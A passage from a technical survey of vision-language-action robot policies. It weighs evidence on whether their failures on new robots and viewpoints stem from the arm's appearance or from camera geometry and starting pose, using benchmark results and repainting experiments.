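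A false image of the arm was harder to overcome than a black one. In some simulated trials, Suh and colleagues froze the third-person image at the start, so the arm appeared still while it was moving. Even with correct readings, π0.5 succeeded in only 5.8% of these trials, compared with 28.9% when the image was black. On the Spatial tasks, the frozen image led the arm to exceed its joint speed limits in 85.3% of runs, which never happened with a black image. The readings evidently did not override the frozen image. This resembles the case of $\lambda=1$ in the earlier example, where the estimate of the gripper's position never changes and so the commanded movement never shrinks.

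When the cameras work normally, readings add little. *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?* compares versions of π0.5 on 45 simulated kitchen tasks. Without readings, the average success rate was 54.6%. Five ways of supplying current readings raised it by 1.1 to 3.1 points, and only the largest gain was clearly distinguishable from zero. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Think Proprioceptively*, tested a different model on chains of five tasks. The model completed an average of 4.44 tasks per chain both without readings and with readings fed to the action module.

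The cameras usually supply most of what these policies need. This could be because the policies locate their own arm in the images, or because the wrist camera shows the gripper and target together. Repainting the arm is more likely to matter in the first case, since only then does the policy have to recognise its hand from across the room.

A policy can use joint readings to focus its processing on the hand, as well as to work without seeing it. *Think Proprioceptively* introduces a policy that uses both the instruction and the robot's state to choose which squares of the image to process. The squares chosen using the state followed the gripper and its contact area. Training encourages this to some extent, because it penalises overlap between the squares chosen using the state and those chosen using the instruction.

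Joint readings can also make a policy worse at using images. In *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that policies given both images and joint readings performed 15.8% worse in simulated tasks than policies given images alone. To find out when the problem arose, they had an image-only policy perform an assembly task and replaced its actions with those of a policy using both inputs for ten steps at a time. This did little harm during steady movements but noticeable harm when the robot had to locate a part. They attribute this to joint readings reducing the training loss quickly, which leaves less pressure to learn from images.

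Zhao and colleagues traced a similar failure to the height reading. In their pen-holder task, a version of π0 with joint readings succeeded in all 30 trials at the training table height of 80 cm, but in none when they lowered the table to 72 cm or raised it to 90 cm. When they shifted the height reading to compensate for the table, the policy succeeded in every trial at both new heights.

In the two-dimensional example, accurate readings provide $h$, but the correct movement depends on $c-h$. If $c$ hardly varies in training, the policy can learn which movement goes with each value of $h$ and ignore the cup. That policy might work well with a repainted arm but fail when someone moves the table.

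### Predictions about position, paint and joint readings

The most distinctive test would be to edit the third-person image so that the whole robot appears 5 cm to the left of its true position, with everything else unchanged. If the policy uses that image to locate its hand, its next movement should shift to the right, and doubling the displacement should roughly double the shift. If the policy merely reacts badly to unusual images, there is no reason to expect its errors to be in that direction.

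Repainting should hurt performance only to the extent that it makes the hand harder to find. An orange gripper that stands out from the table should cause less trouble than one that blends in, even if both colours are new to the policy. Repainting the small palm should also have more effect than repainting the much larger forearm. The forearm should matter more if the main problem is overfitting to whatever takes up the most space in the image.

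Joint readings should reduce the harm from repainting, especially in policies that have only a third-person camera, and less so in policies that already have a good wrist view. If the readings did not reduce this harm in a policy with only a third-person camera, even though it used them when the arm was hidden, the harm would probably have some cause other than self-location.

Training on many robots should help a policy find hands of different shapes and colours, but the policy would still need to see the hand. If the only camera is a third-person one, hiding the robot from it should therefore reduce performance about as much as it would for a policy trained on one robot, unless the policy can use joint readings instead.

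## A rival account: failures come from camera geometry and starting pose

A rival explanation is that policies fail in new settings mainly because the camera has moved or the arm starts from an unfamiliar position, and that the arm's appearance is only a minor cause. Either change breaks the relation the policy has learned between positions in the image and the robot's movements.

### How a moved camera misdirects a policy

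In the earlier two-dimensional example, the gripper was at $(10,0)$, the cup at $(10,20)$, and the policy moved a tenth of the way to the cup at each step. Suppose the policy steers by the gap it sees between the gripper and the cup, and someone turns the overhead camera by 30 degrees. The gap keeps its length but points the wrong way, so the first movement is about $(-1,1.73)$ instead of $(0,2)$. If the camera turns by an angle $\theta$ and the policy covers a fraction $k$ of the gap at each step, each step multiplies the remaining distance by

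$$\sqrt{1-2k\cos\theta+k^2}$$

With $k=0.1$ and $\theta=30°$, the factor is 0.915, compared with 0.9 for an unturned camera. The gripper follows a curve and arrives slightly late, but it still gets closer at every step as long as $\cos\theta>k/2$, which here holds for camera turns of up to 87 degrees.

A policy that has instead memorised a movement for each place in the image can't correct itself like this. If moving the camera makes the cup appear 5 cm to the left, the gripper goes 5 cm too far left and stays there.

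Current policies seem to memorise a good deal. *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions* (2025) reports a test on LIBERO's Object tasks, where the target is always either in the centre of the scene or in the top-right corner. Four policies, including π0 and OpenVLA-OFT, still succeeded in 86% to 99% of trials when all tasks with a central target used the instruction for cream cheese and all tasks with a corner target used the instruction for alphabet soup, whatever the target actually was. When the target was anywhere else, all four failed every time. The camera stayed fixed in this test, but a policy that ties actions so tightly to image positions should also do badly when the camera moves.

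### A repair with 4,096 numbers

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think*, argue that a new viewpoint upsets only the visual encoder's output, and that the rest of the policy remains competent. They tested this on π0.5 by correcting the encoder's output and leaving everything else alone:

1. They recorded one human demonstration of each LIBERO task from the new viewpoint.
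2. Between the encoder and the rest of the model, they inserted the correction $\hat F=(1+\gamma)\odot F+\beta$. Here $F$ is the feature vector of an image square, $\gamma$ rescales each of its 2,048 numbers, and $\beta$ shifts each of them.
3. They froze the original model and trained only $\gamma$ and $\beta$, which together hold 4,096 numbers. The same values applied to every square of every image.
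4. They ran the corrected policy from the new viewpoint.

Average success rose from 48.5% to 87.1%. A larger repair, with 4.7 million parameters inside the encoder, reached 90.8%, and a standard fine-tuning method that trained 467 million parameters across the model reached 90.3%. Each policy had one demonstration per task from the new viewpoint, so these results are not zero-shot.

The smallest repair is the most informative because it only scales and shifts the features by fixed amounts, which can't add information about the current scene. Suppose one feature gives the cup's sideways position, $x$, and from the new viewpoint it becomes $0.5x+3$. Multiplying by $1+\gamma=2$ and adding $\beta=-6$ recovers $x$. But if the encoder now produced a 3 wherever the cup was, no scale or shift could recover the position. So whatever the repaired policy used to find the cup must already have been in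 the features (or in the wrist image), which is why Li, Zhang and colleagues describe the features as misaligned.

Whether a small repair works depends on where in the model it is made. On a benchmark that combined changes in camera, lighting, texture and image noise, the model scored 83.6% with no repair and 90.5% with the scale-and-shift correction. Adding trainable tokens to the model's input, with 131,000 parameters, lowered the score to 75.1%.

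It's less clear what the correction fixes. It applies the same change to every square, so it can't move the cup's features back to the square where the cup used to appear. Perhaps the frozen part of the model can already handle the new layout once the features have a familiar range, or perhaps $\beta$ signals that the camera has moved.

The policy also had a wrist camera, whose mounting hadn't changed. Huang and colleagues found that a public version of π0.5 could work with the third-person image blacked out, so another possibility is that the correction partly reduces the influence of misleading third-person features. Repeating the experiment without a wrist camera would test this.

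The supplement to *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* gives an inconclusive theoretical justification. By its theorem, if the correction brings the new features close to the average training feature, the policy will act nearly as it would on that average. Setting $\gamma=-1$ and $\beta$ to the average meets this condition exactly, but the policy then receives the same features for every image. The supplement also describes consistent success on five tasks with a real Franka arm after the larger repair, but gives no success rates.

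The best evidence in this work for the geometric account may be how π0.5 performed before any repair. It succeeded in 96.2% of trials with new lighting and 96.0% with new background textures, about twice its success rate with new cameras.

### What LIBERO-Plus means by a "robot" change

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, found a similar pattern in several other policies. They changed one aspect of the LIBERO tasks at a time and measured these success rates (in %):

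| Policy | No change | Camera | "Robot" | Lighting | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 25.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 85.8 | 92.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 68.2 | 92.5 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 79.6 | 78.5 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 73.0 | 67.7 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 59.1 | 80.0 |

According to the documentation, the tests in the "robot" column change only the arm's initial joint angles, by random amounts of 0.1 to 0.5 (presumably radians, so up to about 29 degrees). The supplement to the published version of *LIBERO-Plus* gives the same definition. The arm keeps its colour, shape and gripper, so these tests don't measure the effect of its appearance, although the column is easy to misread that way.

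*IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) ran six newer policies on LIBERO-Plus, three times each. Success averaged 58.26% under camera changes, 60.35% under robot changes and 95.42% under lighting changes. The robot figure measures how well policies cope with a different starting pose, not whether they would cope with a different-looking arm. The paper misdescribes the robot category as "robot appearance or embodiment", which would make the 60.35% look like strong evidence for embodiment-specific bias.

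They nevertheless interpret the results geometrically. They suggest that the visual features largely compensate for changes in lighting, whereas changes to the camera or robot alter how the image relates to the geometry that matters for action.

Camera position and starting pose are also separate problems, since a policy can handle changes in one but not the other. *ΔWAM* (2026) introduces a policy that learns to predict how the scene will change as well as what to do. The policy succeeded in 96.2% of trials with new starting poses but only 60.9% with new cameras. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), camera position was the only one of the seven kinds of change that made the policy fail outright, reducing its success rate to 9.8%.

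To reduce these failures, Fei and colleagues fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 trajectories with varied cameras, lighting, backgrounds, objects, instructions and image noise, but without varying the starting poses. Success under camera changes rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, while success under new starting poses rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. If a policy's demonstrations all begin from nearly the same pose, it has little chance to learn how to proceed from another, however well it processes the image.

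The ranking of the categories depends on how large the designers made each change. LIBERO-Plus moves the camera through angles of 15 to 75 degrees around the scene and up to twice as far away, and there is no common scale for comparing that with a coloured lamp. It also excludes tasks that all or most of its baseline models could solve, which affects the scores in every category. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports similar results for another policy (65.67% for cameras, 60.77% for starting poses, and about 94% to 95% for lighting and textures). It warns that the categories differ in difficulty and that the comparison doesn't establish causes.

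Not every policy follows the ranking. FastWAM, one of the six policies in IndustrialVLA-Bench, did worse with new backgrounds (66.57%) than with new starting poses (72.04%).

### Moving the wrist camera

Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026), in *RoboLab*, took policies trained on real recordings from DROID and tested them in a realistic simulator. For their sensitivity tests they used two simple tasks, which were to put a banana, or a banana and a cube, in a bowl. Some of the success rates (in %) were:

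| Change | π0.5 | π0-FAST | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of the light | 96.7 | 93.3 | 6.7 |
| Shadows | 100 | 90 | 0 |
| Background | 85 | 70 | 25 |
| Table texture | 87.5 | 60 | 22.5 |
| External camera moved | 85 | 45 | 50 |
| Wrist camera moved | 60 | 25 | 10 |

Yang, Dagli and colleagues conclude that lighting and texture matter little. This fits π0.5 but not π0, which did better with the external camera moved than with a new background or table. π0 was generally weak on this benchmark, but it succeeded in 70% of trials in dim light, so it was capable of the tasks.

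The wrist-camera result is better evidence for the geometric account. Moving that camera hurt every policy more than moving the external one, and in successful runs the wrist camera was usually close to its normal position. A wrist image shows little of the arm, so the look of the forearm or elbow can't explain the drop in performance. But tilting the wrist camera changes which movement will bring the gripper to an object at a given place in the image.

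### No major benchmark repaints the arm

None of LIBERO-Plus, IndustrialVLA-Bench and RoboLab recolours or reskins the arm while keeping its pose fixed. The seven kinds of change that Fei and colleagues use to compare LIBERO-Plus with six other benchmarks don't include the arm's appearance either. The closest thing to such a test is still the gift-wrap experiment, which Li, Hsu and colleagues ran in addition to their standard changes to background, lighting, distracting objects, table texture and camera position.

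The benchmarks give the geometric account only limited support. They show that moving the camera usually hurts performance more than changing the walls or the lighting, but not that it hurts more than repainting the robot's arm, because nobody has measured both effects on the same scale.

### How a policy could tell where its camera is

If the relation between image and movement depends on the camera's position, a policy that works from several viewpoints has to determine that position. *Do You Know Where Your Camera Is?* (Jiang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) studied whether policies infer it from the background.

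They built two versions of six simulated tasks and varied the camera in both. In the fixed version, the robot always stood in the same place relative to the table and floor, so the pattern of the floor could reveal the camera's position relative to the robot. In the randomised version, they moved the robot on the table and the table on the floor, which made those clues useless. Neither version used a wrist camera. A policy called ACT, which predicts short sequences of actions, did worse in the randomised version of every task.

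They then gave policies the camera's position directly. For each pixel, they added six numbers that describe its line of sight:

$$r=(d,\ p\times d)$$

Here $d$ is the direction of the line and $p$ is any point on it, such as the camera's centre. The choice of point makes no difference, because sliding $p$ along the line adds a multiple of $d\times d$, which is zero. Adding this camera information raised success for all three policies tested on all six tasks, by 0.4 to 34.8 percentage points. ACT gained most in the randomised scenes, which suggests that much of its difficulty there came from the missing camera position and not just the extra variety.

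The policies also did best when they output changes in the hand's position instead of absolute positions. That fits the example of the turned camera, where a policy steering by the gap could tolerate a large error. The team found the same benefit from camera information on a real UR5 arm, after covering the background with green cloth to remove the clues it gave.

When the table and floor can't show where the camera is relative to the robot, the main remaining cue in the image is the robot itself. Its base would be especially useful because it doesn't move during the task. Jiang and colleagues ask how a policy could work out the camera's position if the robot is barely visible, but they didn't hide or repaint the base to test whether policies use it. If policies do use it, the geometric and appearance accounts overlap, because a policy that fails to recognise a repainted base would misjudge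 the camera's position and reach for the wrong place.

### The reply from the appearance side

Someone who thinks the arm's appearance matters can accept nearly all of these results. Tolerating new wallpaper doesn't imply tolerating a new arm, because a policy can ignore the wall but may need to find its hand. The gift-wrap experiment also left the geometry essentially unchanged, yet both policies did worse. (New table patterns did harm too, so the effect isn't obviously special to the arm.)

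Li, Hsu and colleagues adjusted the look of a simulated scene piece by piece, trying to make three policies' success rates on drawer tasks match their real-world rates. When the scene had a real photograph as its background and a realistic drawer, giving the robot realistic colours cut the average gap between simulated and real success from 25.3 to 13.6 percentage points. But with the original simulated background, the robot's colours made no difference or widened the gap. They suspect that policies perform worse when parts of a scene don't match each other, so the effect of repainting an arm may depend on what surrounds it.

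The wrist camera may also help the policies that cope well with new lighting. Without it, OpenVLA-OFT's performance drop under new lighting grew from 11.3 to 27.1 percentage points. OpenVLA, which has only a third-person camera, almost always failed under new lighting. The claim that policies tolerate changes in appearance is therefore false for OpenVLA, the model whose arm-like patches started the discussion.

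The repair by Li, Zhang and colleagues shows where in the model the problem is but not which part of the image caused it, so it doesn't rule out an effect of the arm's appearance either. A new viewpoint shows the arm from an unfamiliar side, so some of the misaligned features may represent the arm. Repainting the arm could also shift the features in a way that a similar correction would fix.

The patches are also hard to explain on the geometric account, because they make policies fail even when the camera and starting pose are exactly as in training. A patch may cause a policy to misestimate the position of the robot's hand, which is in a sense a geometric error, but one with a visual cause.

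I think the geometric account is probably right about what most often makes current policies fail on these benchmarks. But the policies could still depend substantially on the arm's appearance, because the benchmarks don't measure that dependence.

### Predictions for a repainted arm and a turned floor

If the arm's appearance is a minor cause, repainting it while keeping the camera and starting pose fixed should lower the success rate of a policy like π0.5 by only a few percentage points, about as much as new lighting or textures. Moving the camera should lower it far more, even if the arm keeps its original paint. Training the scale-and-shift correction on images of a repainted arm should help little, because the repainting would have caused only a small drop.

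The errors should also have a predictable direction. Suppose someone rotates the pattern on the floor and table by 20 degrees but leaves the camera, robot and objects in place. If a policy infers the camera's position from the background, the direction of its reach should be off by a similar angle. If the new pattern merely disrupts the policy, its errors should have no consistent direction.

Another test would be to train two policies in Jiang and colleagues' randomised scenes, both with joint readings and no wrist camera, give only one of them the camera's position, and then repaint the robot's base. If the robot's look matters mainly as a clue to where the camera is, repainting should impair the policy that lacks the camera's position and barely affect the other. If it impairs both equally, the dependence on appearance has some other source.

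If this account is right, a policy's failures on a new arm should depend on how that arm differs from the old one in shape, reach and camera placement, and making the new arm look like the old one should recover little of the lost success.

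## What happens when a policy sees a different arm

One way to test the geometric account is to paint the training robot over the new robot in each camera image before the policy receives it. *Mirage* (Chen, Hari and colleagues, 2024) did this and recovered much of the lost success for small policies trained on a single robot, contrary to that account's prediction. The evidence on current VLA models is more mixed, partly because few researchers have separated the effect of a robot's look from the effects of other differences between robots.

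### Two faults that hide each other

Replacing a Franka with a UR5 changes the mechanics as well as the image. The same command moves the two arms by different amounts, and their grippers may have fingers of different sizes or sit at different angles on the wrist. Someone often has to move the camera too.

The effects of these changes don't simply add up. Let $S(v,m)$ be the success rate on the new robot. Here $v=1$ if the policy sees the training arm and $v=0$ if it sees the new one, while $m=1$ if an engineer has adapted the commands to the new robot's mechanics and $m=0$ otherwise. The cost of the new arm's look is

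$$S(1,m)-S(0,m)$$

which depends on $m$. Suppose that either fault alone ruins every trial, and that fixing both gives 90% success. With unadapted commands, the arm's look costs nothing, because the robot fails anyway. With adapted commands, it costs 90 points. Someone who painted the new arm without adapting the commands would see no improvement, and might wrongly conclude that appearance doesn't matter.

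### Moving a policy between arms without cameras

Chen and colleagues therefore began with policies that did not need to see the robot. They trained most of these on a simulated Franka, using the exact poses of the gripper and the objects instead of images. To run such a policy on a new robot, at every step they had a virtual Franka copy the new robot's gripper pose and then carry out the policy's command. The new robot then moved its gripper to match the virtual Franka's.

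Copying the resulting pose, instead of the command, corrects for differences in dynamics. A command to move 2 cm might move one robot by 1.8 cm and another by 1.2 cm in the same time, because their controllers respond differently. The success rates (in %) for a UR5e show how much this matters:

| Task | Franka | UR5e, Franka gripper, same commands | UR5e, Franka gripper, corrected | UR5e, own gripper, corrected |
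|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a block | 100 | 91 | 99 | 100 |
| Stack blocks | 95 | 36 | 96 | 86 |
| Move a can | 98 | 87 | 98 | 88 |
| Assemble two pieces | 96 | 44 | 91 | 89 |
| Fit a square nut on a peg | 81 | 10 | 74 | 69 |

With the correction and the Franka's gripper, the UR5e did almost as well as the Franka. The other arms mostly did too, which is why Chen and colleagues call the kinematic differences relatively insignificant. On the peg task, however, success fell to 34% on a Kinova Gen3 and 21% on a Jaco, even with the Franka's gripper. Changing the gripper reduced success more than changing the arm, especially on the Jaco, which almost never completed the peg task with its own three-fingered gripper.

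So the new arms could do most of these tasks if the policy knew where everything was. The remaining question was how much the policy's success rate would fall when it had to get that information from images.

### Cross-painting

Cross-painting edits the image so that the training robot appears to be doing the task. *Mirage* does it for every frame while the new robot is working:

1. From the new robot's joint angles, its 3D model and the camera's position, a renderer works out which pixels the new arm covers.
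2. The software deletes those pixels and fills the hole with colours from around its edge.
3. It computes the pose of the new robot's gripper, then finds joint angles that would put a virtual Franka's gripper in the same pose, opened to roughly the same width.
4. It renders the Franka from the same camera position and pastes it into the image.

The third step is $q_S=\mathrm{IK}_S(\mathrm{FK}_T(q_T))$. Forward kinematics, $\mathrm{FK}_T$, turns the new robot's joint angles $q_T$ into a gripper pose, and inverse kinematics, $\mathrm{IK}_S$, turns that pose into joint angles for the training robot. Only the grippers have to line up, so the Franka's elbow will usually be in a different place from the new robot's. Cross-painting therefore changes the arm's shape and posture in the image as well as its colours.

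In simulation, the software also compares depths, so an object in front of the arm still hides it. Chen and colleagues left this comparison out on real robots because the depth readings were too noisy.

### What painting recovered in simulation

Chen and colleagues trained a small image-based policy on Franka demonstrations of each task and ran it on two new arms. They corrected for dynamics throughout and varied only the picture of the robot. The policy saw either the new arm, a cross-painted Franka, or a perfect rendering of the Franka by the simulator itself. These are average success rates (in %) over the five tasks:

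| Robot and gripper | Policy inputs | New arm visible | Cross-painted | Perfect rendering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UR5e, Franka gripper | images and gripper pose | 25 | 81 | 87 |
| UR5e, own gripper | images and gripper pose | 2 | 71 | 83 |
| Kinova, Franka gripper | images and gripper pose | 23 | 66 | 79 |
| Kinova, own gripper | images and gripper pose | 6 | 61 | 72 |
| UR5e, Franka gripper | images only | 32 | 62 | 83 |
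| UR5e, own gripper | images only | 9 | 46 | 75 |
| Kinova, Franka gripper | images only | 28 | 62 | 81 |
| Kinova, own gripper | images only | 4 | 50 | 69 |

The new arm and the perfect rendering are tested with the same physical robot, gripper and controller, so comparing them isolates the effect of the arm's appearance. In the first row, seeing the wrong arm lowers performance by 63 percentage points. The Franka itself averaged 91%, so all the other differences between it and the UR5e lower performance by only about 4 points.

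Painting fell short of the perfect rendering, particularly for the policies that had only images. In one case it didn't help at all. The image-only policy for the peg task succeeded on the UR5e with the Franka's gripper in 44% of trials without painting and 40% with it, although Chen and colleagues say that painting did significantly better in all cases. (The painted results all come in steps of 4%, which suggests 25 trials each, so the difference could easily be chance.)

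These figures fit poorly with the self-location explanation, which predicts that policies given the gripper's pose would lose less performance when they see a different arm. In all four combinations of arm and gripper, those policies lost at least as much as the ones without the pose. The policies given the pose may have learned to combine it with a familiar picture of the arm, and done worse when the two no longer matched.

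The experiment lacks a control that changes a similar area of the background, so it can't show that the arm matters more than the background. The policies were also very narrow, since each had learned one task from one robot in 84-by-84-pixel images.

### Real robots and real grippers

On real hardware, Chen and colleagues transferred policies from a Franka to a UR5. These policies took in a third-person image and the gripper's pose. The coordinate frames of the two robots' grippers differed by a 90-degree rotation, so the team also had to translate poses from one robot's coordinates to the other's, which they call state alignment. The success rates (in %) were:

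| Task | Franka | UR5, no changes | Alignment only | Painting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a toy tiger in a bowl | 90 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 90 |
| Open a drawer | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Stack cups | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Put a pepper in a toaster | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

As in the imaginary example, each fault hid the benefit of fixing the other. On the drawer task, painting added nothing by itself but 60 points after alignment. On the tiger task, it added either nothing or 40 points. For policies that used only images, painting raised the success rate on the UR5 from zero to between 20% and 60%.

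The team also swapped only the gripper on the Franka, between the Franka's own and one made by Robotiq. With a third-person camera, state alignment alone gave 60% success on the tiger task. With a wrist camera, either alone or combined with the third-person camera, the robot failed every time. Adding painting raised success to 70% with the wrist camera alone and 80% with both cameras. A wrist camera can therefore make a policy more dependent on the robot's appearance when the gripper changes.

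Colour may matter less than shape. When the team made the painted robot 50 units brighter or darker on the tiger task, success stayed at 90% and 80%. Shifting the painted robot by about 30 pixels, which left bits of the real robot uncovered, lowered success more, to 50%.

### Painting the training data instead

*Mirage* needs accurate 3D models of both robots and a carefully calibrated camera. *RoVi-Aug* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024), by a team with many of the same members, avoids these requirements by painting the training images. Software finds the robot in each demonstration image, and a diffusion model (a type of image generator) redraws it as a different robot with the same gripper pose. The software then fills in the background and pastes the new robot on top. A policy trained on the edited images then works on the real second robot without any painting.

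The team tested transfer between a Franka and a UR5 in both directions, with 150 demonstrations per task and the camera in the same position. Because they had aligned the coordinates beforehand, the comparison mainly concerns the images. Each success rate (in %) comes from ten trials:

| Task | Transfer | Unedited data | *Mirage* | Painted data | Painted data, fixed brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
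| Open a drawer | Franka to UR5 | 0 | 60 | 90 | 90 |
| Put a tiger in a bowl | Franka to UR5 | 0 | 90 | 80 | 50 |
| Stack cups | Franka to UR5 | 0 | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| Sweep a cloth | UR5 to Franka | 0 | 100 | 100 | 40 |
| Move a tiger between bowls | UR5 to Franka | 40 | 70 | 80 | 60 |

Policies trained on unedited data failed every trial on four of the five tasks. Training on painted data raised the average success rate from 8% to 76% without any demonstrations from the new robot.

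The last column concerns the arm's brightness, not its shape. The diffusion model was trained on simulated robots, whose lighting didn't match that of the real ones. The team normally varied the painted robot's brightness at random, and when it didn't, average success fell to 50%. In *Mirage*, brightness changes did little harm on one task, so policies evidently differ, and with ten trials per task, chance could have affected the results considerably. Still, the drop fits the narrow-data explanation.

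With painting alone, the policy succeeded at cup stacking 30% of the time. Fine-tuning on five demonstrations from the UR5 raised this to 60%, and ten raised it to 80%. The policy may have improved because it learned how the new robot moves, or just because it was trained on more accurate images of the robot.

Moving the camera could reduce success as much as changing the arm. On the tiger-in-bowl task, a policy trained on unedited data fell from 100% success to zero when the arm was still the Franka but the camera had moved by 10 cm and 20 degrees. Policies trained on painted robots also depended on the camera's position. Their average success over four tasks was 88% with the original view, 23% after the same move and 8% after a move of 25 cm and 35 degrees. Training on synthetic views as well as painted robots raised success after the two moves to 68% and 38%.

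Painted data can also keep a policy from associating each task with only one robot. Chen and colleagues combined Franka data for one tiger task with UR5 data for the other, then added painted versions with the robots exchanged. The policy performed both tasks on both robots, succeeding in 60% to 80% of trials. The experiment didn't include a policy trained on the unpainted mixture, so we can't tell how many of these successes depended on the painting.

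### Blacking out every robot

Robot-aware control, an older method described in *Know Thyself* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2021), removes the robot's appearance instead of replacing it. The system learns to predict how an action will change the scene, then searches for actions that should make the scene match a goal picture, and it doesn't imitate demonstrations.

Hu and colleagues split the prediction into two parts:

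$$P(r',w'\mid r,w,a)=P_r(r'\mid r,a)\;P_w(w'\mid w,r,r',a)$$

Here $r$ is the robot's state, $w$ is the camera image with the robot blacked out, $a$ is the action, and a prime marks the next moment. The robot part, $P_r$, comes from the robot's known mechanics and needs no training data. The world part, $P_w$, learns how objects move when a robot pushes them. To use a new robot, one replaces $P_r$ and keeps $P_w$.

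Researchers trained the part of their system that models the world on about 1,800 videos of a WidowX 200, a cheap arm with five joints, then used the system to push objects with a Franka, which has seven. The system succeeded in 22 of 30 trials, while a conventional version that predicted whole images never succeeded. The researchers describe this as the first transfer of a visual skill between real robots without further training.

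The contrast of 22 successes to 0 overstates how much the arm's look affected what the model had learned. The conventional version also scored its plans by comparing the whole predicted image with a goal picture that contained no robot, so the arm itself counted as an error and the model tended to pull it back towards its base. When Hu and colleagues gave the conventional predictor a score that ignored the robot, it succeeded in 6 trials. The gap between 6 and 22 is a better estimate of how the unfamiliar arm affected the predictions. In those predictions, the model could draw the old WidowX over the Franka instead of moving the Franka.

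In simulation, the team also tried using CycleGAN, an image-translation network, to turn images of a new robot into images of the old one. The images looked convincing, and the system pushed objects successfully in 12 of 20 trials but never completed a pick-and-place task. Its grasp was usually unstable, and the block slipped. For painting, an accurate gripper position seems to matter more than a realistic surface.

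### Repainting the arm for current VLA models

All these systems are much smaller and narrower than today's VLA models. The closest current equivalent is in *VLA-Trace*, where Shi and colleagues edited the robot out of LIBERO images, or changed its surface, while the simulated Franka itself stayed the same. They applied each edit to every camera view the policy used. The average success rates (in %) over the four task sets were:

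| Edit | π0.5 | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.6 | 69.5 | 96.2 |
| Robot black | 72.2 | 3.5 | 87.5 |
| Robot pixelated | 68.0 | 2.6 | 92.1 |
| Robot in background colour | 30.4 | 0.1 | 77.9 |
| Arm without gripper black | 81.7 | 21.7 | 91.9 |
| Gripper black | 79.9 | 60.8 | 94.6 |
| Background black | 61.4 | 39.5 | 69.2 |

Two image edits give fairly direct evidence that OpenVLA is particularly sensitive to how the arm looks. Turning the robot black hurt performance more than turning the background black, even though the background normally fills more of the image. Pixelating the robot lowered OpenVLA's performance by 67 points, while pixelating the background lowered it by only 3. This second comparison is a little unfair because a plain wall looks much the same when pixelated.

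Blackening the links of the arm lowered OpenVLA's score by 48 points, compared with only 9 for the gripper. Wang, Han and colleagues made their patches by attacking OpenVLA, so it makes sense that the patches resembled arm joints rather than fingers.

The newer models, π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT, behaved differently. They lost between 4 and 19 points when the robot was black or pixelated, but more when it blended into the background. Black paint leaves the robot's outline visible, so these models seem to depend more on seeing where the robot is than on seeing what its surface looks like. The gripper mattered most for π0.5, which lost 53 points when the gripper was hidden in the background colour and only 7 when the rest of the arm was. This result agrees with the self-location explanation and with the experiments in which Suh and colleagues made parts of the robot invisible.

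Averages can still hide large effects. Making the robot black hardly affected π0.5's success on the Spatial and Object tasks, but cut it from 75% to 30% on the long tasks.

A black Franka still has the outline of a Franka, with the elbow in the same place as in the training images. These edits therefore test colour and texture well, but probably understate the effect of a robot with a different shape.

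### Giving current models a different robot

Niu, Xie and colleagues (2026) changed the whole robot in *SkelWAM*. Their benchmark, LIBERO-Cross10, tests Franka-trained policies on ten other arms. In 1,000 trials per policy, π0.5 succeeded in 0.1% and OpenVLA-OFT in 0.2%. FastWAM, a policy that also learned to predict future images, succeeded in 0.4%, with or without cross-painting. A version trained on painted robots in the style of *RoVi-Aug* reached 7.1%.

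This doesn't necessarily refute *Mirage*, because painting can't help while something else is still causing every trial to fail, and the benchmark also changes the grippers, mountings and cameras. Niu and colleagues passed each policy's commands through inverse kinematics for the new arm. That may reproduce the commanded movement but not the movement the Franka would actually have made, and *Mirage* relied on correcting for that difference. Niu and colleagues also adapted the painting methods to a different policy, so they weren't testing the original systems.

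Niu and colleagues' method succeeded in 43.3% of trials. It replaces every robot in the images with the same kind of stick figure, and the policy predicts where the stick figure should go next. A separate solver converts that prediction into joint movements for the arm. When they trained the policy on ordinary images but kept the shared action format, it failed all 1,000 trials. So leaving the robot's appearance unadapted can be enough to make a current model fail completely, even after much of the action side has been adapted.

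Success fell to 0.1% when the training signal for the body part of the action was also removed. Dropping posture only from the solver lowered success by just 2.4 points, so the larger drop doesn't show that the new arms had to copy the Franka's posture.

The new arms could physically do the tasks, so limits on their reach or grip don't explain the VLA models' near-zero scores. In *Supply Geometry, Learn Execution*, Magassouba (2026) trained a policy with only 30,000 parameters on Franka data and gave it the poses of objects instead of images. It succeeded in 80.2% of trials on five of the benchmark's arms, where *SkelWAM* averaged 33.0%. This test resembles the camera-free one in *Mirage*, except that separate software estimated the object poses from images. But the policy also expresses its movements relative to the hand and is largely shielded from changes of camera, so the whole gap can't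 be attributed to the arm's look.

A policy can still work on an unfamiliar arm. *Toward Embodiment Equivariant Vision-Language-Action Policy* (2025) describes policies that learned a pick-and-place task from 1,000 demonstrations on a simulated UR5 and then ran on a Fanuc arm. They failed completely with most ways of representing actions, but success stayed high with one that accounted for the robot's geometry, even though the new arm looked different and had not been painted over in the images.

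Published results disagree about how badly standard models do on a new arm. In *Think Less, Act Early* (2026), OpenVLA-OFT moved from a Franka to an xArm7 without further training and succeeded in 61.2% of Spatial tasks and 58.4% of Object tasks. Niu and colleagues measured a 1% success rate for the same model and arm. The tasks only partly overlap, and the gripper, camera and controller could easily matter more than the model, so a figure for "zero-shot transfer to a new arm" means little without those details.

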